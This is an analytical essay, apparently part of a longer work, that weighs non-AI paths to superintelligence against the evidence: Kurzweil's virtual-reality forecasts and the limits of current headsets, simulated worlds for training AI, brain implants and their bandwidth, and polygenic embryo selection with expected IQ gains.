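Kurzweil expected convincing VR well before the nanobots. *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post, reproduces the main claims. He predicted that by 2019 people would communicate and use the web mainly through three-dimensional displays in glasses and contact lenses. Realistic environments for sight, sound and touch would let people do almost anything with anybody at any distance. VR supplied from inside the nervous system would follow in the 2020s.

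In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and asked volunteers to score them from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five, and they judged all five false. One of these was that an "all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing". The others were:

- Phone calls routinely include high-resolution 3D images, projected through displays worn at the eyes.
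- People can be fooled about whether someone else is physically present.
- The technology is popular for medical examinations and for sex.
- People often prefer virtual contact even when their partner is nearby.

These five failures amount to closer to one or two independent ones. Hardly anyone was going to prefer virtual contact to a partner in the next room without convincing touch, so the last two statements had little chance of coming true once the tactile environment failed to appear.

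The Covid-19 pandemic was then an unusually good opportunity for remote presence. In 2020, offices and schools closed in much of the world, and consumer headsets had been on sale for several years. People still mostly met through video calls on flat screens. Kurzweil was right that much human contact could move online, but it didn't need the immersion he thought would make it attractive.

His forecast for the 2020s has a few years left to run, but it depends on nanobots that nobody has built.

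### What headsets can and cannot do

Headsets have improved most for sight. In September 2026, Meta showed its Meta VR Glasses, which weigh about 100 grams, compared with about 515 for its Quest 3 headset. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that the glasses connect by cable to a separate computing unit and will go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Heer (2026) notes in *‘Mark’* that three pairs would cost only a little more than one Apple Vision Pro. The controls have improved too. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) describe in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* goggles that people operate with their voice, eyes, hands and fingers.

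Headsets still show less detail than the eye can see. A person with normal sight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across. Matching that over a view 100 degrees wide and high would take 6,000 × 6,000 pixels, or 36 million, per eye. The Quest 3 has about 4.6 million per eye. Because the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze, a headset that tracks the gaze can use less computing power by drawing the rest of the scene coarsely, but its display still needs fine pixels wherever the eye might look.

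Headsets can also cause eye strain and blur, because most of them place the whole image at one optical distance. When a virtual object comes close, the eyes turn inwards to look at it but must stay focused further away.

Sound is easier to simulate because it reaches the brain mainly through two ears, and headphones can control what each ear receives. Software adjusts the timing, loudness and tone at each ear to imitate a source in a given place, and updates them as the head turns. With careful measurement of the listener's ears, the result can be very hard to tell from a real loudspeaker.

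Touch is much harder to simulate. An adult has well over a square metre of skin, which senses pressure, vibration, stretching, heat and pain. Most consumer controllers only vibrate. Specialised gloves do better. HaptX's G1, for example, presses on each hand at 135 points and can resist finger movement, but it needs its own supply of compressed air.

Even a perfect glove could not stop an arm from passing through a virtual table. That would take a device that pushes back on the arm while braced against the floor or a wall. The device must also update faster than a headset, which can redraw its picture about 90 times a second. Engineers usually update forces about 1,000 times a second to make a hard surface feel hard.

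Balance is a different problem, because the inner ear detects real acceleration. Suppose a virtual car accelerates from rest to 100 kilometres an hour at 3 metres per second squared. A machine that reproduced the sensation by moving the person would have to carry them about 130 metres. Flight simulators tilt the seat instead, since the inner ear can't easily distinguish a steady tilt from steady acceleration. An 18-degree tilt would be enough for the virtual car, but the machine has to tilt slowly or the passenger notices the rotation. Someone wearing a headset on a sofa sees movement that their inner ear doesn't detect, which makes many people feel sick.

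Smell has no equivalent of the three primary colours that a screen mixes to make all the others. The human nose has about 400 types of receptor, and most odours activate several of them. A scent device therefore has to carry a supply of prepared odours and clear each one away before releasing the next.

Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid these mechanical problems by sending signals straight to the nerves, but that would take much better brain-computer interfaces than anyone has built.

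### Has VR paid for better interfaces?

Vinge thought that a sufficiently close interface between person and computer could make the user superhumanly intelligent. If millions of people bought headsets, the profits might pay for a series of closer interfaces, even if the first customers only wanted to play games. Meta has invested the most in this market, and its results are the best available test of this idea.

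Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets and smart glasses, has not made a profit so far. Meta (2026) reported an operating loss of $8.6 billion for the division in the first half of the year, on revenue of $833 million. In the third quarter, revenue fell 6% from a year earlier to $443 million, which Output Lag attributes to lower Quest sales. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts total losses from late 2020 to the middle of 2026 at about $88 billion.

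The 6% fall is a rough guide to demand for headsets. The comparison quarter was unusually strong because shops were stocking up for the holidays, according to UploadVR's *Meta Reality Labs revenue up as retailers stock Quest 3S* (2025). This makes the fall look worse than it was. But growing sales of AI glasses offset some of the drop in headset revenue. The losses also include spending on those glasses, so VR alone did not cost $88 billion.

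After a $6 billion loss in a single quarter, Meta cut hundreds of jobs from the division and put Horizon Worlds, its main VR meeting place, into maintenance mode. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that the company would slow its VR investment "to focus on delivering personal super intelligence first", according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*. He still expects VR to lead to everyday glasses that combine the physical and digital worlds. Personal superintelligence is his term for an AI agent for each user. The current version, Muse, fills in forms and pays bills, which is a long way from superintelligence in the usual sense.

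*Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's admission that he had expected VR and the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, to reach the mass market before AI. AI got there first and became Meta's spending priority. Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than all the losses Reality Labs had accumulated. AI's earlier success is good evidence that it did not need a VR boom, but much weaker evidence about whether immersive VR is technically possible. Reviewers have liked the new hardware. Newton (2026), in *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?*, called the VR Glasses "amazing" while doubting the company's wider vision.

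Meta's spending produced some better interfaces, but not the kind Kurzweil wanted. In 2017 the company announced a project to let people type 100 words a minute by thought, using sensors outside the skull. In 2021 it stopped developing a headset for this purpose and concentrated on a wristband that detects the electrical signals controlling the hand's muscles. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people wearing the band could write about 21 words a minute by making handwriting movements without a pen.

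The change makes commercial sense, because someone who wants to choose from a menu needs a device that is cheap, comfortable and good enough, and few people would have brain surgery to do that. Consumer interfaces may therefore improve for years without bringing a direct link with the brain much closer.

VR also uses the graphics chips that later became important for AI, but video games had created a large market for these chips long before modern headsets appeared.

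### Simulated worlds as a training ground for AI

The best case for VR as a step towards superintelligence comes from programs trained in simulated worlds. The program receives a description or picture of its surroundings and chooses an action. The simulator works out what happens next and gives a score, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely in future. Engineers can run thousands of copies of the simulation at once, often faster than real time, and without damaging physical robots.

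However, simulators get details such as friction slightly wrong, and a program that relies on those details fails on a real robot. A common remedy is to vary the details at random during training, so that the program learns to cope with a range of conditions. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the solution took 15 turns, but only 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. In 2023 researchers in Zurich reported that a drone trained mainly in simulation had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

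People had to write the physics and build the scenery for these simulators. A newer approach uses a world model, a neural network that learns from video to predict what happens after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it at 24 frames a second. DeepMind called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", because they could supply an unlimited variety of places for agents to practise. But Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and agents could perform only a limited range of actions in them.

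SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent from 2025 that follows instructions in video games, could also act in unfamiliar worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind system from that year. It improved at some tasks through its own play. Gemini, DeepMind's language model, proposed those tasks, scored the attempts and supplied much of the agent's reasoning. In this case, progress in language models helped the agent more than the virtual world helped language models.

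Dreamer 4 is a purer test, because it practised entirely inside its own world model. It first learned to predict the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then improved its play inside that model. In the real game, it was able to mine a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. The robots in Moravec's forecast were to rehearse their actions in a similar way, using an internal simulator.

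Simulated three-dimensional worlds have contributed a lot to robotics, particularly to walking and flying, but little to the most capable AI systems. Those systems learned mainly from text, computer code and images, and then from practice on tasks such as mathematics and programming. A program that writes code and runs it to see whether it works is also learning in an artificial environment. If such environments count as simulated worlds, then simulated worlds have been very important to AI, but these environments have no visual scenery and can be built without virtual reality headsets.

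Training in realistic worlds therefore speeds up the development of robots and perhaps of AI that has to understand physical space. It could become more important if world models stay accurate for hours instead of minutes. Even then, AI would not need immersive VR. VR is difficult mostly because it has to deceive human senses, whereas a program can receive images directly as numbers.

Headsets themselves have one direct use in training robots. An operator wearing a headset sees through the robot's cameras and guides its arms by moving their own hands. The robot is then trained to copy the recordings. Several research groups have used Apple's Vision Pro for this, but the headset is convenient, not necessary, since others collect the same kind of data with hand-held controllers or a second pair of robot arms.

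## Can brain implants make people much more intelligent?

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines rather than be left behind by them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that in the 2030s nanobots will link the neocortex to computers in the cloud. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review of the book, quotes his view that the merger will end up "expanding our intelligence millions-fold".

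Kurzweil's prediction rests on his theory of the neocortex. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he described it as about 300 million small pattern recognisers arranged in levels. The lowest levels respond to features such as edges and lines, higher ones to letters and words, and the highest to abstractions such as irony. Human ancestors evolved a larger neocortex than other primates, and Kurzweil credits the extra levels with language, art and science. Computers in the cloud would add more levels without being limited by the size of the skull.

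To make people much more intelligent, a brain implant would have to read from enormous numbers of neurons and send back signals that the brain can use. Computers connected to the implant would also have to do some thinking that the person experiences as their own. Existing implants can read and send signals to a limited extent, but they don't do any of this thinking.

### How an implant reads and writes

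When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes slightly for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. During training, the patient tries to make certain movements or say certain sentences, and software learns which patterns of firing go with which attempts, without having to identify what any single neuron represents.

An implant writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. The current spreads, so it activates many cells together instead of the particular ones that a natural sensation would. Stimulating the visual cortex usually makes a person see a spot of light, while stimulating the area that handles touch produces a feeling such as pressure or tingling at some point on the hand. These signals are crude but can still be useful. In 2021 a group in Pittsburgh reported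 that artificial touch halved the time a paralysed man needed to handle objects with a robot arm.

### What patients can do

The best-documented recent results come from implants that restore speech. In 2023 a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in a part of the brain that coordinates speech (UC Davis Health, 2026). The patient, Casey Harrell, has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. When he tries to speak, the system picks words from a vocabulary of 125,000 and reads them out in a copy of his former voice.

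Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). He rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, and was able to fix another 13%. Nature Asia reports that he averaged 56 words a minute and that his word accuracy in structured tests was over 99%. A different implant had reached 62 words a minute by 2023, but it got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of this size. Since then, implants have become more accurate and have been used without a research team present, but they have not become faster.

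Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has the best-known implant. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation on the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, and it lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about the movement. In November 2026 the company said it had worked with more than 30 participants and that American regulators had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application for approval. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational.

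Neuralink also has a speech trial. In *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, Myle reports that the trial has had an early success but has no peer-reviewed data yet.

Restoring sight is harder because the implant has to send signals to the brain rather than read signals from it. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a trial of artificial vision as upcoming, and the company has so far put the device in a blind cat. Science Corporation, a rival, instead places a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels under the retina, and special glasses project the scene onto the chip in infrared. A European trial published in 2025 tested the chip in people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Sight improved meaningfully in 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with it, and many could read letters again, though only in black and white.

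The most successful device of this kind, the cochlear implant, is much older. It stimulates the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, and more than a million people have received one. Speech often sounds strange at first, but most adults learn to understand it over the following months.

All these devices replace a damaged link to a brain that otherwise works. Harrell's thinking was clear before the operation, and the implant gave him a way to express it. That is a great benefit to him, but 56 words a minute is about a third of the speed of ordinary speech. Even an implant that gave a healthy person faster speech or sharper sight would not make that person better at reasoning. Success in restoring functions is therefore good evidence that electrodes can exchange signals with the brain, but weak evidence that they can make people more intelligent.

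### How many neurons can a device reach?

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at how many individual neurons researchers had managed to record at once since the 1950s. The number had doubled about every 7.4 years. Suppose that implants can now follow 1,000 neurons and that Kurzweil's link needs 100 million, or about 0.1% of the brain. The gap is a factor of 100,000, which takes 16.6 doublings:

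log₂(100,000) × 7.4 ≈ 123 years

On that trend, the link would be ready around 2150. For it to be ready by the end of 2039, the number would have to double about every nine months. The target of 100 million is only a guess, but even a target of one million neurons would take about 74 years to reach on the same trend.

More wires alone are unlikely to break the trend. Each of Neuralink's threads carries 16 electrodes, so 100 million electrodes would need about six million threads, and each thread displaces some brain tissue. Other methods might do better:

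- **Light.** Researchers can already record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, far above the old trend. They use animals whose neurons glow when active, and they look through a window in the skull. Doing the same in people would require gene therapy as well as surgery, and brain tissue scatters light too much for the method to reach far below the surface.
- **Transplanted neurons.** Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain by themselves, and a device would read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. The inventors include two founders of Science Corporation. A patent doesn't show that the method works in people.
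- **Ultrasound.** Active neurons draw in more blood, and ultrasound can map the flow. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a company's account of its own work, says that the physics allows a million separate pixels across the brain. Each pixel would still cover tens of thousands of neurons, and blood flow changes over seconds, much more slowly than neurons fire. Aleph has published a detailed image of blood vessels through an intact skull, but an image of vessels is a long way from a reading of someone's thoughts. Another company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million for an ultrasound interface, as Constantin (2026), in *The pieces are finally in place*, reports.
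- **Nanoparticles.** In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to deliver charged particles to the brain through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed was a mock-up.

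Devices that avoid open-skull surgery usually record a weaker signal. Synchron's implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). From inside the vessel, its 16 electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, not individual ones. That is enough to select items on a screen, but much less than Kurzweil's proposal requires.

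### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would be an important route even if engineers could build good ones. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and electrodes can move. In Arbaugh's case, some of Neuralink's threads pulled out of the brain within weeks of the operation, and the company had to change its software to make up for the lost signals. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person has less reason to, because they can get most of the benefits of a computer by looking at a screen.

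Bostrom also pointed out that the eyes already take in data very quickly, with the retina putting out nearly 10 million bits a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the same figure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the maximum capacity of the optic nerve at about 100 million bits a second. They calculate that someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than four gigabytes. At its maximum capacity, the optic nerve could carry that much in about five minutes. People can't learn a lifetime's worth of facts in five minutes, so the delay must come after the eye.

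His last objection is that nobody could simply copy knowledge into a brain. Unlike computers, which store files in standard formats, each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, and the neurons that respond to a concept in one person have no exact counterparts in another. The brain would have to learn to interpret an implant's signals, as it learns to read. Cochlear implants show that an adult brain can do this for sound, but they stimulate a nerve with a known and orderly layout, and researchers know of no similar layout for ideas.

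### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also argue that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. To measure the rate, they count the distinct choices a person makes and ignore variations that don't matter to the task. An expert typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

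Slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, before making any moves.

The table gives more of their estimates. Harrell's rate comes from applying their typing formula to his 56 words a minute.

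| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Writing with a handwriting implant (2021) | 1.5 |
| Speaking with Harrell's implant | 5 |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Musk has said that Neuralink is meant to give people enough bandwidth to be "symbiotic with AI", because he thinks fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. People could think or do any of about a thousand different things in the next second, so they feel as if they could do them all at once, but they do them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through any implant, and that a telephone would work just as well.

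The figure is uncertain. The paper's table lists speech at 39 bits a second, three times the rate it gives for listening to speech, mostly because the two estimates use different amounts of context to predict the next sound or letter. But even 50 bits a second is a tiny fraction of what a screen can display, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

Critics have focused on what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious control of movement, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle similarly calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the position of 14 major joint groups ten times a second, with ten possible positions each, takes about 465 bits a second. Angle also argues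 that detecting even a slow decision can require a detailed reading of the brain, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate.

Angle works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants, but he is right about prosthetic limbs and artificial sight. Someone who wants to feel a hand or see a face needs far more than 10 bits a second. But these arguments don't show that anyone would reason faster, because describing a body's posture in more detail doesn't increase the number of decisions behind it.

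Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes might bring diminishing returns. Extra channels help at first because they reduce errors and let the software decode the person's intention sooner. After that, the limit is how quickly the person forms and confirms intentions. Even if an implant detects a half-formed sentence, the person still has to confirm that they want to say it. Jiang also doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the hands and muscles it was learned with. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain.

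### What could a direct link do that a screen can't?

Kurzweil has a possible answer to the 10-bit argument. The limit applies to what a whole person consciously does, but he wants to add parts to the brain, and the parts of a brain exchange far more than 10 bits a second. For example, the brain's two halves communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, without having to put their work into words. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, so the bundle might carry up to 2 billion bits a second.

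An artificial extension of the cortex might work in the same way, pursuing many lines of thought in parallel and passing on only the useful results. Meister told Scientific American that nobody knows why people can't have a thousand thoughts at once, so nobody can be sure that the limit would survive such a change. But in the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

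But the corpus callosum also provides evidence against Kurzweil. Surgeons have cut it in some people with severe epilepsy, separating the left half of the cortex from most of the right. These patients have trouble with tasks that require both halves to share information, but their verbal intelligence and problem-solving change very little. A very fast link to much more cortex apparently adds less to general reasoning than one might expect, even when the two halves developed together.

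Implants seem more likely to bring modest gains in convenience and learning, far short of a millionfold increase in intelligence. An implant could pick up things a person never types, such as where their attention is, when they notice a mistake or when they stop following an explanation. An AI tutor with those signals might teach better than one limited to a screen. An implant could also save the seconds people spend reaching for a device, which is roughly what Kurzweil means when he calls the smartphone a barrier between people and AI.

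If the computers did most of the thinking, the added intelligence would come mostly from AI. Bostrom argued in The Conversation that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines, because the limits of machine hardware far exceed those of any biological cortex. A person with a fast link to a superintelligent system might benefit greatly from it, but the system would have to exist first.

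### Has any implant improved a healthy person's reasoning?

None of the implants described here has made anyone much more intelligent. Their makers test them on people with an illness or injury, and the trials measure whether patients can speak, see, move or control a computer.

The closest evidence comes from memory experiments on people with severe epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. In 2018 an American team published results from 25 such patients who learned lists of words. When software detected signs that the brain was about to store a word badly, it stimulated the temporal lobe. Patients recalled about 15% more words as a result. But a 2016 study of 49 patients found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring area, both central to memory, made recall worse. The timing and place of stimulation clearly matter,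 and remembering more words from a list is very different from reasoning better.

A fair test of Kurzweil's claim would compare healthy people who have an implant with similar people who use the same AI on a screen. If the first group solved unfamiliar problems much better, the direct link to the brain would be providing a benefit beyond that of the AI itself.

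## Could genetic selection or better-connected groups produce superintelligence?

Parents can already pay a company to predict the intelligence of their embryos, and the internet already connects most people on Earth. Bostrom counted stronger versions of both among his five paths to superintelligence. Neither path needs surgery or electrodes, so the problems of brain implants don't apply. The main doubt is whether the gains could ever be large enough to get there.

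### Scoring an embryo

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests and estimate how strongly each variant correlates with higher or lower results. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for the variants a person carries. It is a statistical prediction, and researchers mostly don't know which variants cause the differences or how.

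In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for about five days and takes a few cells from each so that a laboratory can read the DNA. Clinics have long used this procedure to avoid diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. To select for intelligence, the parents also get a polygenic score for each embryo and choose the embryo with the highest score.

Polygenic scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* points out that most studies compare unrelated people. A variant that is common in well-educated families will correlate with high test results even if it has no effect on them, because the children also grow up with educated parents. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so only a score's ability to predict differences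 within families would help the parents choose among them.

### How much would the best of ten gain?

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is:

gain = i × σ × r

Here i is how far, on average, the highest of several random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The term σ is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 in the population, so if half of the variance lies within families, σ is 15/√2, or 10.6 points. The term r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings. A score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ among siblings has a correlation of √0.10, or 0.32. The gain is therefore 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.32, or roughly 5 IQ points over an embryo picked at random.

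The table repeats the calculation for other scores and other numbers of embryos.

| Share of sibling differences explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| 19% | 5 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| 33% | 7 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 9 points | 12 points | 19 points |

These figures assume that IQ and scores follow a bell curve, that parents choose embryos only by score, and that the variants will have the same effects in the child as in the older people researchers studied. They also assume that any embryo could become a baby, which is too optimistic. *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting the results of screening for disease, is the first to allow for embryos that fail to implant, and its developers found that earlier models had overestimated the benefits. If each of ten embryos has only an even chance of leading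 to a birth, the gain falls from 5 points to about 4. Many couples also have far fewer than ten embryos to choose from.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom made the best-known estimates in a 2014 paper. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which is the spread from genetic differences alone if genes account for half of the variation in IQ. Their figure therefore applies to a perfect genetic score and matches the bottom row of the table. The post predicted an accurate model within five to ten years. Ten years later, the best scores explain between a tenth and a fifth of the differences.

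Even the theoretical limit is lower for scores that use only common genetic variants. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern estimated that these variants explain at least 33% of the variation in test results, and put the upper bound on the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points.

### What companies sell, and what geneticists think of it

Live Science (2026) names four companies that sell polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the first companies in the field refused to predict traits such as IQ, until Nucleus did so in 2025. Herasight soon followed with a predictor it said was worth 6 to 9 IQ points. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that the Nucleus service cost $5,999 at launch.

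Nucleus says its current model explains about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability within families, based on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the company's most striking number, 14.3 IQ points, is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one is half that, 7.2 points. The formula gives almost the same answer, so the company's arithmetic is sound if the 19% figure is right.

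The figure is plausible, but it depends on how one measures intelligence. The developers of a rival score tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found a within-family effect of 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation and a gain of about 6 points. The intelligence test had only 13 questions, and correcting for its unreliability raised the effect to 0.46, or about 21% of the variation. The correction is reasonable because genes affect a child's ability, not the random error in a short test. But the company keeps its scoring method secret, so nobody else can check the result. One of the paper's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting it for that reason.

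Other researchers find that the scores predict less well within families. Lin and colleagues note in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* that scores explain up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, but that cognitive and educational traits also show the strongest signs of family effects. The scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. The rival score kept about 66% of its effect in African American children and 59% in East Asian American children, so a gain of 5 points would shrink to about 3.

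No company has compared its IQ predictions with the adult IQs of children born after embryo selection, because those children are not adults yet. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog recommended that the embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics change or drop several claims. The watchdog found no evidence that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal.

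Professional bodies object even to the medical uses. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and that clinics should not offer it at this time. Its ethics committee considers selection for nonmedical traits outside the scope of reproductive medicine. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes work by the economist Patrick Turley and colleagues, who modelled a choice among ten embryos and found that the reduction in disease risk was usually very small and highly uncertain. However, Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that the companies' promises have exposed a divide among scientists.

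A common worry is that selecting for intelligence might also select for something harmful, since most variants affect several traits. The rival score's developers looked for side effects on 20 psychological measures and found mostly good ones, including fewer symptoms of ADHD. This is reassuring about a gain of 5 points but is only weak evidence about what would happen after ten rounds of selection.

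*SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Two decades of that rise added more points than choosing the best of ten embryos with a 10% score would, and reached nearly everyone, but did not produce superintelligence.

### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom thought that selecting once would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They expected much more from repeated selection, which would work as follows:

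1. Score a number of embryos and keep the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to something large.

They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 65 IQ points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten, with diminishing returns. A person 130 points above average would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, which is why repeated selection is the only genetic method that Bostrom's case for superintelligence depends on.

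These estimates again assume an almost perfect score. With a 10% score, ten rounds would add 50 points at most, and probably much less. Most variants in a score are only markers located near the variants that affect the trait, and each round of reproduction separates some markers from those variants. Each round also leaves less variation to choose from. Nobody has such an extreme score, so researchers couldn't check whether the score still predicted anything at that level.

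Selection can change a trait greatly. Breeders in Illinois selected maize for oil content for more than a century and produced kernels several times as oily as the originals. But they could measure the oil after every harvest, while someone selecting embryos every six months would rely on the same genetic predictor each time, without ever learning how intelligent the intermediate generations would have been.

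The method also needs human eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Japanese researchers bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs in 2016, but doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and made the eggs discard about half of their chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry, cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Repeated selection would require such a birth first, and researchers would then need much more evidence to show that ten rounds in a row are safe.

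Prospective parents might not want children conceived this way. To avoid inbreeding, a laboratory would have to start with many donors, so the children would be less related to the people raising them. In surveys the entry cites, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom replied that IVF was similarly unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

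### Editing instead of choosing

Embryo editing could in theory add genetic variants that neither parent has. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for the work. Companies are now trying to make embryo editing respectable. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics in New York, which is testing its technology on cells and hopes to repair genes that cause disease.

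Raising intelligence by gene editing would take many more edits than repairing one faulty gene. The common variants with the largest known effects change IQ by around 0.3 points per copy, so a gain of 15 points would take at least 50 such edits without a serious mistake. Most variants have far smaller effects, so the number would probably be in the hundreds. Geneticists would also have to know which variants cause the difference, because editing a marker that is merely inherited alongside a causal variant does nothing, although such a marker is good enough for embryo selection.

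Another idea is to select eggs and sperm before fertilisation, since a man produces millions of sperm but a couple has only a few embryos. But reading a sperm's DNA destroys the sperm. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey of such proposals, discusses capturing the four cells that descend from one precursor, so that reading the DNA of some would reveal the DNA of the others. Its author thinks this is impractical at present.

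### The twenty-year wait

If parents choose an embryo in December 2026, the child will be born in the autumn of 2027. The child will turn 18 in 2045, the year Kurzweil gave for the singularity, and might finish a doctorate around 2054. Repeated selection would take longer. If the first birth from laboratory-grown eggs came in 2033 and researchers immediately began ten six-month rounds of selection, the resulting children would be born around 2039 and start doing research in the 2060s.

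This delay also weakens any biological version of Good's intelligence explosion. A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines. The logic carries over, but each cycle takes a human generation. The commenters also pointed out that even a person with an extraordinary IQ couldn't be an expert in every field, because study time is limited.

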